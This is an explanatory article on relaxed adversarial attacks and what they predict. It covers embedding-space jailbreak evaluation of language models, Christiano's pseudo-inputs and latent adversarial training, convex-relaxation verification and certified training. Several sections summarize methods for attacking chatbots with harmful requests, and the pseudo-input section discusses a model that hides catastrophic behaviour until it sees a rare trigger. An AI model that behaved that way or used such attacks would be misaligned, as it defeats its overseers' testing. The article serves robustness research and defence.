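# When attacks in a relaxed space predict vulnerabilities in the real input space

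## What a relaxed attack is, and what it can predict

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input designed to make the model fail. For example, a spammer swaps a word so that a filter lets the message through, or a malware author pads a program with harmless code until the detector passes it. Against a chatbot, the attack is usually a prompt, and the failure is an answer the developer trained the model not to give. Defenders also look for such inputs, either to measure how fragile a model is or to train it to resist them. They often search something easier than the set of inputs an attacker could send. This may be the vectors of numbers a model computes with, a geometric region drawn around the inputs, or the prompts that another model writes when it plays the attacker. Such a search leaves open how closely the failures it finds relate to attacks someone can carry out, and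 how much finding none should reassure a defender.

### Why defenders search a substitute

Text is the clearest example. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The standard way to attack a neural network is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most worsens the model's behavior, and then take a small step in that direction. This works for images because pixel values can change slightly, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Trying every combination of tokens is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁹⁴ ways to append twenty tokens to a prompt. However, the model represents each token at its input as a vector, called an embedding, which can be changed by any amount. A defender can therefore run the gradient attack on the embeddings and accept that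 the result doesn't correspond to any actual text.

Attacks that produce real text are slow. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) combined six published methods into one simulated attacker that tries 727 prompts for every harmful request. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, this took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, while a gradient attack on embeddings took about 5. For their test set of 300 requests, that is about six days per model instead of 25 minutes. The simulated attacker is usually too slow for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a model or generate fresh attacks at every step of training.

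A large enough relaxed space might cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on known attacks has struggled to fix failures that differ from them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, notes that users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developer spent on the same search.

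### The two spaces and the map between them

The real input space is the set of inputs an attacker can actually deliver, such as text, working files, physical objects or network traffic. The relaxed space is a substitute set that is easier to search or bound. A map takes each real input to the point that represents it in the relaxed space. For example, it can take a token to its embedding, or a prompt to the hidden state it produces (the vector a network computes at an inner layer). A relaxed attack is a point in the relaxed space that makes the model fail. A realizable attack is one in the real input space.

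*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a real attack requires in software, where a detector turns each program into a list of features and classifies the program from that list. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine cleaning such as the removal of dead code. The paper also notes that the map from programs to features is usually neither injective nor surjective. A relaxed attack may therefore correspond to many real programs, because different programs can share a feature vector, or to none, because some feature vectors belong to no program.

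That leftover region is the slack, the part of the relaxed space that corresponds to no real input. When the relaxed space consists of a network's internal states, a state is called reachable if some real input produces it. Slack makes false alarms possible, which are relaxed attacks with no realizable counterpart. The opposite error is a miss, a realizable attack that the relaxed search does not cover. If every realizable attack under study has a counterpart in the relaxed space, a property called containment, then an exhaustive search has no misses. A relaxed space can have slack and also lack containment, because it can include points that match no real input while leaving out some realizable attacks. Prompts from a simulated attacker are unusual in having almost no slack, since they are already text that anyone could send, but they leave out any attack the simulation never writes.

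Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems relating relaxed attacks to realizable ones. The first is that a realizable attack on an object exists only if a relaxed attack on its features exists. This holds because they derive the limits on feature changes from the limits on real changes, so everything the attacker can do to the program falls inside the relaxed space. The second is that a relaxed attack guarantees a realizable one if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features. They give images as an example, since an attacker can set each pixel of a digital image independently. The condition generally fails in software, where code that adds one feature also adds others, such as the parameters of a function call and the libraries behind it. The condition is stronger than an attacker needs, because one relaxed attack that some real program can reproduce is enough.

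### A model that reads three words

Suppose a model takes a single word as input, and an attacker can choose that word from three options. The three words have embeddings (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). The model computes a score from the coordinates x and y, and a positive score means the input is safe. The real input space contains only these three points, so the lowest score among them determines whether an attack exists.

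Suppose the defender searches a region of the plane instead. The region could be the convex hull of the words, which is the triangle with the three words at its corners. It could also be the box in which x and y each run from 0 to 2, or the ball (here a disc) of radius 1 around (0,0). The ball is the natural choice for someone who thinks of an attack as a small change to an original word.

| Score | Lowest over the words | Region searched | Lowest over the region | Outcome |
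|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − x − y | 1 | hull | 1 | correct |
| 3 − x − y | 1 | box | −1, at (2,2) | false alarm |
| 1.8 − x − y | −0.2 | ball | about 0.39 | miss |
| 1.5 − 2xy | 1.5 | hull | −0.5, at (1,1) | false alarm |

With the score 3 − x − y, the hull gives the exact answer despite its slack, because a linear function on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner, and each corner is a word. The box adds a corner at (2,2), which combines the x of one word with the y of another. No word has both coordinates, so the failure there is a false alarm.

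With the score 1.8 − x − y, two of the three words break the model. Both lie outside the ball, at distance 2 from the origin, and the lowest score inside the ball is 1.8 − √2, or about 0.39. A defender could widen the ball to radius 2, so that it contains all three words and exposes the failure. But the wider ball raises a false alarm on a model with the score 2.5 − x − y. That model is safe on every word, with a lowest score of 0.5, but its score falls to about −0.33 in the ball.

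For the score 1.5 − 2xy, even the convex hull of the words gives a false alarm. Each of the three words has a zero coordinate and so scores 1.5, but the point halfway between (2,0) and (0,2) scores −0.5. Every convex region that contains the words also contains their hull, so none can avoid this false alarm. The hull and the words agree exactly when the score is linear, but this does not hold in general for neural networks, which are nonlinear.

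A relaxed attack can also correctly indicate that a model is vulnerable even when the point it finds is not a real input. For the score 1.8 − x − y, the worst point of the box is (2,2), where the score is −2.2. No word corresponds to that point, but the model is vulnerable to the words at (2,0) and (0,2). The attack is enough for a defender who only wants to know whether the model is vulnerable, but not for one who wants to use the attack to repair it, because (2,2) is not one of the inputs that needs fixing.

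### Certificates, rankings and hardening

Researchers who claim that relaxed attacks predict real ones may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The strictest form of prediction is a certificate, which is a proof that no point in a stated set makes the model fail. If the relaxed space contains every realizable attack, the lowest score over it is at most the lowest score over the real inputs, so a positive minimum in the relaxed space implies that the model is safe on real inputs. Slack in the relaxation doesn't invalidate the proof, but it leaves some safe models uncertified. The proof has to cover the whole region, as convex bounds on networks do. A gradient search that finds no attack isn't a proof, because its steps may have gone in the wrong direction.

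A looser claim is that relaxed attacks predict a ranking, so that models which fail more under relaxed attack also fail more under real attack. This can hold even if neither failure rate is accurate by itself. Evaluators want this kind of prediction in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on whether attacks on a model's activations or weights can inform them about prompt attacks nobody has foreseen. Beyer and colleagues tested rankings on 33 open models. They scored each model by its attack success rate, here the share of the 300 harmful requests for which at least one of the 727 prompts worked, and checked how well three tests that take little compute predicted the resulting order. The tests were a gradient attack on the embeddings, a forced affirmative opening to the model's reply, and the bare harmful request with no attack.

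Across model families, the bare request ranked the models best. Its rank correlation with the full attack was 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Yet it succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests for nearly every model except the extremely weak ones. The embedding attack was a better linear predictor of the full attack's success rate. It also ranked the models better when the evaluator could test fewer than 50 requests, because a rare success is easy to miss in a small sample. Still, the bare request's results show that a test can rank models well without being a strong attack in a relaxed space, even if it covers only a tiny part of the real input space and misses almost all the vulnerabilities there.

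Hardening is a claim about training: if a developer trains a model on relaxed attacks, real attacks will succeed less often. The usual form of such adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an example from the data D, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the model does worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization searches S for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. The result depends heavily on S, which the developer must fix before training starts. In a relaxed defence, S is a region of embeddings or hidden states, and the developer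 hopes that what the model learns there carries over to text. If S includes hidden states that no prompt can reach, the model uses part of its capacity on threats that do not exist, according to a project description from the University of Oxford.

The three-word model separates the three claims. Let model A have the score 3 − x − y, which is safe on every word, and model B the score 0.9 − x/2, which fails on (2,0) with −0.1. The box contains all the words, so a box with no failures is a valid certificate for either model. But the box ranks the two models in the wrong order, since its lowest score is −1 for A and −0.1 for B, and failures cover 12.5% of its area for A and 10% for B. A training run that moved from A to B would appear to make progress against relaxed attacks while creating a real one. Training against the box guarantees safety on the words only if it removes every failure from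 the box. Raising the constant in B from 0.9 to 1.1 does this, and so repairs the failure on (2,0). Training against the box can therefore harden B, even though the box ranks A and B wrongly.

The ball of radius 1 fails in different ways. Among models with the score c − x − y, for any constant c, the lowest score is about c − 1.41 in the ball and c − 2 over the words, so the ball ranks every pair of such models correctly. It still can't serve as a certificate, because any c between 1.41 and 2 leaves no negative scores in the ball but two broken words. The correct ranking also doesn't imply that training on the ball will help. Suppose training starts from 1.2 − x − y and ends at 2 − x² − y². The lowest score rises from −0.21 to 1 in the ball but drops from −0.8 to −2 over the words. The ranking was correct for models of the form c − x − y, but training can produce a model of another form that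 does well only in the ball. Another run from the same start might end at 1.8 − x − y/2. This model is more robust because one of the two broken words is repaired, but the other still scores −0.2 even though the ball has no negative scores, so the ball is still not a certificate.

These functions are contrived, and actual training may not produce anything like them. But they show that success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another. A study that finds a high rank correlation has not shown that training on the same attacks will help, and a successful defence does not show that the relaxed test can rank models from different developers.

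### Christiano's pseudo-inputs

In AI safety, the general idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who worried more about inputs that a developer cannot produce at all than about speed. A model might behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophic in a situation that arises only years later. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published those factors, so an adversary would have to factor the number to produce a failing input, whereas the model only has to check that the factors multiply to RSA-2048.

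Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of producing a concrete input. He called such a description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without supplying the factors. He required that the model still be able to avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and that the adversary be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model does behave unacceptably, if one exists. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. The first requirement also rules out some descriptions. The adversary may propose "an input that contains X", but not whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone, because that description assumes the failure and no model could pass.

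Hubinger, who wrote the post at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, turned this into a training penalty. In his first version, an amplified overseer (for example, a person who can consult the model itself) names the pseudo-input on which the model M is most likely to go wrong, then judges whether M would behave unacceptably there. If so, M pays a penalty. This version needs a sharp line between legitimate and illegitimate descriptions, which is hard to draw, so Hubinger replaced the line with a probability. He treats a pseudo-input α as a yes-or-no property of real inputs, and writes C for the event that M behaves unacceptably:

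$$P(C \mid \text{deployment}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha \mid \text{deployment})\cdot P(C \mid \alpha,\ \text{deployment})$$

The product is the probability that the described situation occurs and the model fails in it. This can't exceed the total probability of failure, so the maximum over descriptions is a lower bound on that total, and equals it when a single description covers every failure. In principle, this version also handles slack, because a situation that can never occur has probability zero and adds nothing to the penalty. However, someone has to estimate the probabilities. An adversary could even propose "an input on which M is unacceptable", which is accurate but unhelpful because it leaves all the work to the estimator.

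Hubinger therefore lists three conditions that the estimator and the adversary must meet. First, a low estimate must mean that the risk is low, which makes it a statistical form of certificate. Second, if a model is dangerous, the adversary must be able to find a description that convinces the estimator of the danger. Third, there must be a good model that is not too hard to find and that the estimator can confidently clear. Hubinger considers the third condition the most critical. An estimator who cannot see inside the model will stay uncertain by default, which helps catch bad models but prevents the estimator from clearing good ones, so he concludes that the scheme's success depends on transparency.

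The Alignment Research Center has since worked on the estimates themselves and expects its methods to supply the relaxation that Christiano's proposal needs. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the clearest example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that yields one particular code is computationally infeasible, but one can easily estimate how often that code appears by treating the output as random, which gives odds of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The practical results are weaker. The paper tested methods on language models of one, two and four layers, estimating the chance of output tokens that appear between once in a hundred thousand and once in a billion inputs. Methods that steer the search towards real inputs with the rare output did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.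 Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, still argued that looking inside the model is more promising.

Christiano's two requirements conflict, because every pseudo-input added to the allowed set gives the adversary another way to win and the model another input to withstand. In the three-word model, where the score is c − x − y, a constant just above 2 makes every word safe, but c must be above 4 for the model to be safe throughout the box. If a constant that high would stop the model from doing its job, the larger region has made the task impossible, even though a model that is safe on all real inputs exists. If the region is shrunk to the ball, a model with c at 1.5 passes even though it is unsafe on some words.

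*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the same dilemma for an adversary who edits a language model's hidden states directly. Without limits, this adversary always wins, because it can make the model output the word "kill" by pushing the last layer towards the tokens that spell it, and no amount of training could prevent this. Jermyn therefore proposes keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. But a reader of the post replied with Christiano's RSA-2048 case. Suppose one activation becomes very large whenever the input contains the factors, and stays near zero otherwise. A capped change to that activation would be too small, so the adversary would have to change many earlier activations slightly so that together they have the same effect as the factors, which might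 be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones.

Jermyn hoped that developers could tune the limits on the adversary by experimenting on small models, because an adversary with too much freedom wins every time, which is easy to notice. Too little freedom is harder to notice, since the adversary may find nothing in a dangerous model, just as it would in a safe one.

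## Convex relaxations in neural network verification

A formal verifier starts from the exact set of inputs it must cover and only enlarges it, so the adversary never has too little freedom. In the standard task, an image classifier labels one image correctly, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same for all the resulting images. For each wrong class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The image is safe if the lowest margin, across all wrong classes and resulting images, is positive.

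Computing that minimum exactly is hard. The networks in this literature alternate linear layers, which take weighted sums, with a nonlinear function called ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. The ReLUs make the exact problem NP-complete, and known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. A convex relaxation replaces each ReLU with a convex set that contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce. Every real run of the network satisfies these looser constraints, so the relaxed space contains the real one. A positive minimum in the relaxed problem is therefore a certificate that the exact minimum is also positive. The only possible error is a false alarm, where the relaxed minimum is negative because of a combination of hidden values that no image in the input region produces.

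### Interval and triangle bounds

The simplest relaxation tracks a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and offsets b lie in a box with centre c and radius r, where r holds one half-width per coordinate. The outputs then lie in a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the bounds [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, give the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU in [0, 2] and y in [0, 2], so y is never negative.

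Intervals take little more computation than running the network twice, but they don't record how values depend on each other. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) illustrate the resulting loss of precision in *Certified Training* with a one-layer network. The wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the interval bounds allow it to score 0.6 above.

The triangle relaxation keeps some of the dependence. Let z be the input of a ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let y be its output. The relaxation requires

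$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit the formula to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is linear between l and u and needs no relaxation. The relaxation adds slack only at unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative. Because all the constraints are linear, a single linear program covering the whole network can find the lowest margin they allow.

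The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a single input x between −1 and 1, shows the difference between interval and triangle relaxations. Its output equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. Interval bounds put each term in [0, 1] and allow a sum of 2, although x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives the exact bound of 1.

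Now suppose that two separate neurons, a and b, both compute ReLU(x), and the network outputs a − b. The true output is always 0. Intervals allow an output of 1, with a = 1 and b = 0. The triangles allow a to rise to (x + 1)/2 and b to fall to max(0, x), so the output can reach (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. Some slack remains because each neuron has its own triangle and no constraint forces a and b to be equal.

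### Testing and refining a relaxed counterexample

Suppose the specification requires a − b to stay below 0.25. The linear program returns a violation at x = 0, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. To test this relaxed attack, the verifier runs the real network on x = 0 and gets an output of 0. The counterexample is spurious because no input produces the hidden state (0.5, 0).

The verifier can then split the problem on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, and if x ≥ 0, both output x. The network is linear in each case, so the triangles shrink to exact equations, and the verifier can prove that the output is 0. Intervals improve less with the same split, because for x between 0 and 1 they still allow a = 1 with b = 0. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into five equal pieces lowers the interval bound to 0.2, which is enough for this specification, but no finite number of cuts lowers it to 0.

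A spurious counterexample doesn't show that the network is safe. If ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must stay below 0.9, the linear program may again return x = 0, with both terms at 0.5. The real output there is 0, but the network fails at x = 1 and x = −1. Splitting on the sign of x reveals the failure, because the worst relaxed point in each half then matches the network's real output.

This loop of testing an alarm, refining the model and trying again is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and software engineers have long used it to verify programs. Verifiers for neural networks mostly use branch and bound, which splits unstable ReLUs into their two linear pieces and computes new bounds for each case. A network with k unstable ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ cases, so the procedure eventually either proves the property or finds a real failure, though it may take far too long. A verifier can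 also tighten its bounds without splitting, for example by adjusting the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU.

Results from the annual competition for these tools show how many false alarms refinement can dismiss. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 186 properties of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A deliberately minimal tool, which computes bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the properties. The three best tools, which do split, proved 139 and found real counterexamples to the other 47. The minimal tool therefore left 85 true properties unproved.

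Rounding complicates the test on the real network. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a property that held could be counted as violated. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region, and the organizers recompute the output on a fixed reference system. Rounding can also undermine proofs, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

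Verifiers can also contain bugs. On a benchmark of 200 properties of two small vision transformers, one tool reported proving all 200 and the next best 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which they could find attacks, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra 77 proofs are correct. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to output proofs along with their verdicts.

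### The convex barrier

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers hoped that better bounds would make it less necessary. Salman and colleagues developed a framework covering existing verifiers that relax each layer's nonlinearity separately, and showed that none of them can do better than the tightest convex relaxation of each layer. For ReLU networks, that relaxation is the triangle. Solving the dual problem, a common way to compute bounds quickly, has the same limit. For the network a − b, no such method can prove an upper bound below 0.5, although the true output is 0.

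They then measured the barrier's effect in practice. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly takes separate linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every neuron, so they spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years. They tested networks trained normally or against gradient attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The largest perturbation they could prove safe with the relaxation was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest one at which an attack succeeded.

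That gap could reflect weak attacks as well as loose bounds, but another of their experiments separates the two. They also ran an exact solver, with a time limit of an hour, on a small adversarially trained network with ε at 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The solver proved that the network fails on between 16.25% and 34.37% of the test images, counting those it misclassifies without any attack. The best possible triangle relaxation could only lower the upper bound to 61.59%. For at least 27% of the test images, then, the exact solver ruled out an attack that the relaxation could not.

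The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately, given bounds on its input. Branch and bound avoids it by splitting the problem into cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by using a tighter region that encloses a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together. A fast algorithm built on this region outperformed the best possible triangle method. The region wouldn't help with a − b, where each neuron has only one input and the triangle is already the tightest convex region.

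### Training on a relaxation

A developer can also change the network until simple bounds are tight enough. Certified training replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with an upper bound, the loss at the worst scores the relaxation allows. Lowering this bound reduces the real worst-case loss but also penalizes the gap between the two. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen interval bounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Training on the bounds favours weights that widen them less and produces networks with few unstable neurons.

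Salman and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the one above on a relaxation, again with ε at 0.1. The exact solver found an error under attack of 14.45%, and the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%. The slack was therefore less than 3 percentage points, compared with at least 27 for the earlier network. However, this kind of training can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. With ε at 0.3, the network misclassified 39% of the digits even without an attack.

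Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations gave worse results when used for training, even though they certify more images on a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier can prove that the network keeps the correct label under every permitted change. Training with intervals gave 86.8%, while CROWN, a much tighter relaxation that encloses each ReLU between two lines, gave 70.2%. Even a relaxation that is provably tighter than intervals on every network gave only 83.7%.

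They also prove that a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well if the optimizer were perfect, since it can certify every image that the looser one certifies. The problem must therefore be in the optimization, and they trace it to two properties of the bounds. The first is discontinuity, which CROWN's bounds show. CROWN uses the lower line y ≥ 0 when −l ≥ u, and y ≥ z otherwise. Suppose l is −1 and u is just under 1, so that the lower bound on y is 0. If a tiny change in the weights pushes u just over 1, the lower bound drops to −1. The training loss can jump as a result, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Interval bounds change continuously. The second property is sensitivity, meaning that the bounds of some relaxations depend on the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way, which makes gradient steps less reliable.

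*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) takes up this explanation and argues that certified training needs a loss that is both tight and smooth. But Mao and colleagues describe intervals as still the most effective approximation for training, so the best relaxed space for proving that a network is safe differs from the best one for training it to be safe.

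### Training on smaller, unsound sets

Interval training over the whole region penalizes so much slack in the bounds that the network loses accuracy. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, instead runs a gradient attack to find an image with a high loss, then computes interval bounds for a small box around that image, inside the permitted region. Shrinking the box to a point gives ordinary adversarial training, and enlarging it to the full region gives interval training. They also observe that the inputs to ReLU layers in trained networks are more often negative than positive, and prove that in this case halving the width of a box more than halves its average width after the layer.

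The resulting loss is unsound, because a bound over the small box isn't a bound over the whole region. Another method, MTL-IBP, mixes an underestimate of the worst-case loss with an overestimate. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

where L_adv is the loss on an image found by attack, L_ver is the loss from interval bounds over the full region, and α sets the balance.

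These shortcuts don't weaken the final certificate, because after training a branch-and-bound verifier checks each test image over the full region and certifies it only if the proof succeeds. Containment is essential during verification, but training only needs to produce a network for which the proof will succeed. In one setting from the comparison by Mao and colleagues, SABR certified 63.61% of images, while sound interval training certified 55.99%.

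### Certified, robust and clean accuracy

That comparison used a single seven-layer network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ε of 2/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly.

| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
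|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | gradient attacks | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | intervals | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | gradient attacks | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | intervals | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

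Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten. An uncertified image may still be robust, so the true robustness of the attack-trained network at 2/255 could be anywhere up to 72.41%.

For the interval-trained network, attacks and proofs together settle all but 0.11% of images. MTL-IBP leaves about 3% undecided at 2/255 but does better on all three measures. Its clean accuracy is almost 10 points lower than with training on gradient attacks, and its robust accuracy is almost 5 points lower. So a developer who wants a certificate at this perturbation size loses more to reduced accuracy than to undecided images.

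Better tuning has since improved these results at small perturbations. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method's settings automatically and reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy with SABR at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy at 1/255. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.35% with plain interval training and 35.27% with MTL-IBP. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

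They also found that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. Their results were worse when they tuned on separate images. The published percentages therefore overstate how often a proof would succeed on new images, although each proof still holds for the image it was made for.

The competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP, at 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy for 2/255, and 57.19% and 35.49% for 8/255. The certified figures depend on computing time. A wider network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. If all the undecided images were safe, the wider network would score higher, with 74.61% to the narrower one's 72.62%.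 The organizers drew 60 cases of varying difficulty from six such networks. The best tool settled 38 of them, and the minimal tool that never splits found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the cases safe.

Much larger networks do better against attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one with 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a deeper network as first on the same leaderboard. The gap between the best robust accuracy and the best certified accuracy is therefore at least 30 points at this perturbation size. It may shrink if a stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy or a faster verifier raises the certified accuracy.

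### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the stated set of perturbations, so a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object. Certifying against a more realistic change doesn't solve the problem if the permitted amount is tiny. In one competition benchmark, tools try to prove that a classifier for indoor robots keeps its label when the camera moves. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but the benchmark's examples of permitted movement are a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

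Text adds a further difficulty because someone has to translate the attacker's options into a region of numbers. A verifier can do this with a fixed list of synonyms or with rewordings of a whole sentence. For one competition benchmark, researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, embedded each version and drew the smallest box containing the embeddings. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. The classifier fails on each counterexample, but that vector may not be the embedding of any sentence, so running the network on it can't rule out a false alarm about text. The proofs cover the rewordings that the researchers generated, but an attacker can write others whose embeddings fall outside the box.

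## Synonym substitution in text classifiers

If an attacker may only swap words for synonyms from a fixed list, the defender knows every sentence the attacker can send. There are just too many to test. Suppose a film review has 20 words, with six options for each (the original word and five synonyms). The attacker can then choose among 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, sentences. Real reviews are longer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, worked with IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and counted a median of 10³¹ permitted variants per review. For a review x with words w₁ to w_N, the real input space is

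$$S_{\text{adv}}(x)=\{(w_1',\dots,w_N') : w_i'\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}$$

where S(w) is the list of synonyms for w.

The simplest defence would give a word and its synonyms the same embedding, so that no swap could affect the model. However, synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those with their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

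### Balls, boxes and hulls

Defenders have instead drawn three kinds of region around the embeddings. The first is a ball, which limits the total distance the vectors may move. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and every synonym lies at distance 1 from the word it replaces. A ball of radius 1 around the whole sentence contains every sentence with one swap but none with two, since those lie at distance √2. To contain a sentence with all 20 words swapped, the radius must be √20, about 4.5, which lets a single word move 4.5 times as far as any of its synonyms. A separate ball for each word avoids this problem, but each ball still extends equally in all directions, while the synonyms lie only in some of them.

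The second region is the smallest box that contains a word and all its synonyms. Its slack grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A box in 300 dimensions can have 2³⁰⁰ corners, but at most six points in it correspond to permitted words.

The third is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every substitution. Six points span at most five dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 300-dimensional space, whereas the box usually does. The remaining slack consists of blends of word vectors, such as the point halfway between "film" and "movie". Giving each word its own hull adds no more slack, because the combined region is exactly the hull of all the permitted sentences.

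That changes if the attacker may replace only a few words, since separate hulls or boxes allow every word to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a tighter region for this case. They start with the sentences p₁ to p_M that differ from the original x by one swap, and push each of them away from x by a factor of δ, the number of swaps allowed:

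$$z_m = x + \delta\,(p_m - x)$$

The convex hull of x and the points z_m contains every sentence with up to δ swaps. For example, when δ is 3, a sentence with three swaps is the average of three of these points. This hull also introduces some new slack, because the points z_m lie δ times as far from x as a real synonym and correspond to no text.

### Interval certificates for text

Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used interval bounds to certify classifiers without drawing a box around the raw embeddings. Huang and colleagues compute the first layer's output at each corner of their region and draw the box around the results. This gives exact bounds at that layer because the extremes lie at corners, as in the three-word model. Jia and colleagues pass each word through a small trainable layer and draw the box around the outputs. Training this layer can rearrange the words so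 that a box fits them closely. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, they certified at most 52.2% of reviews.

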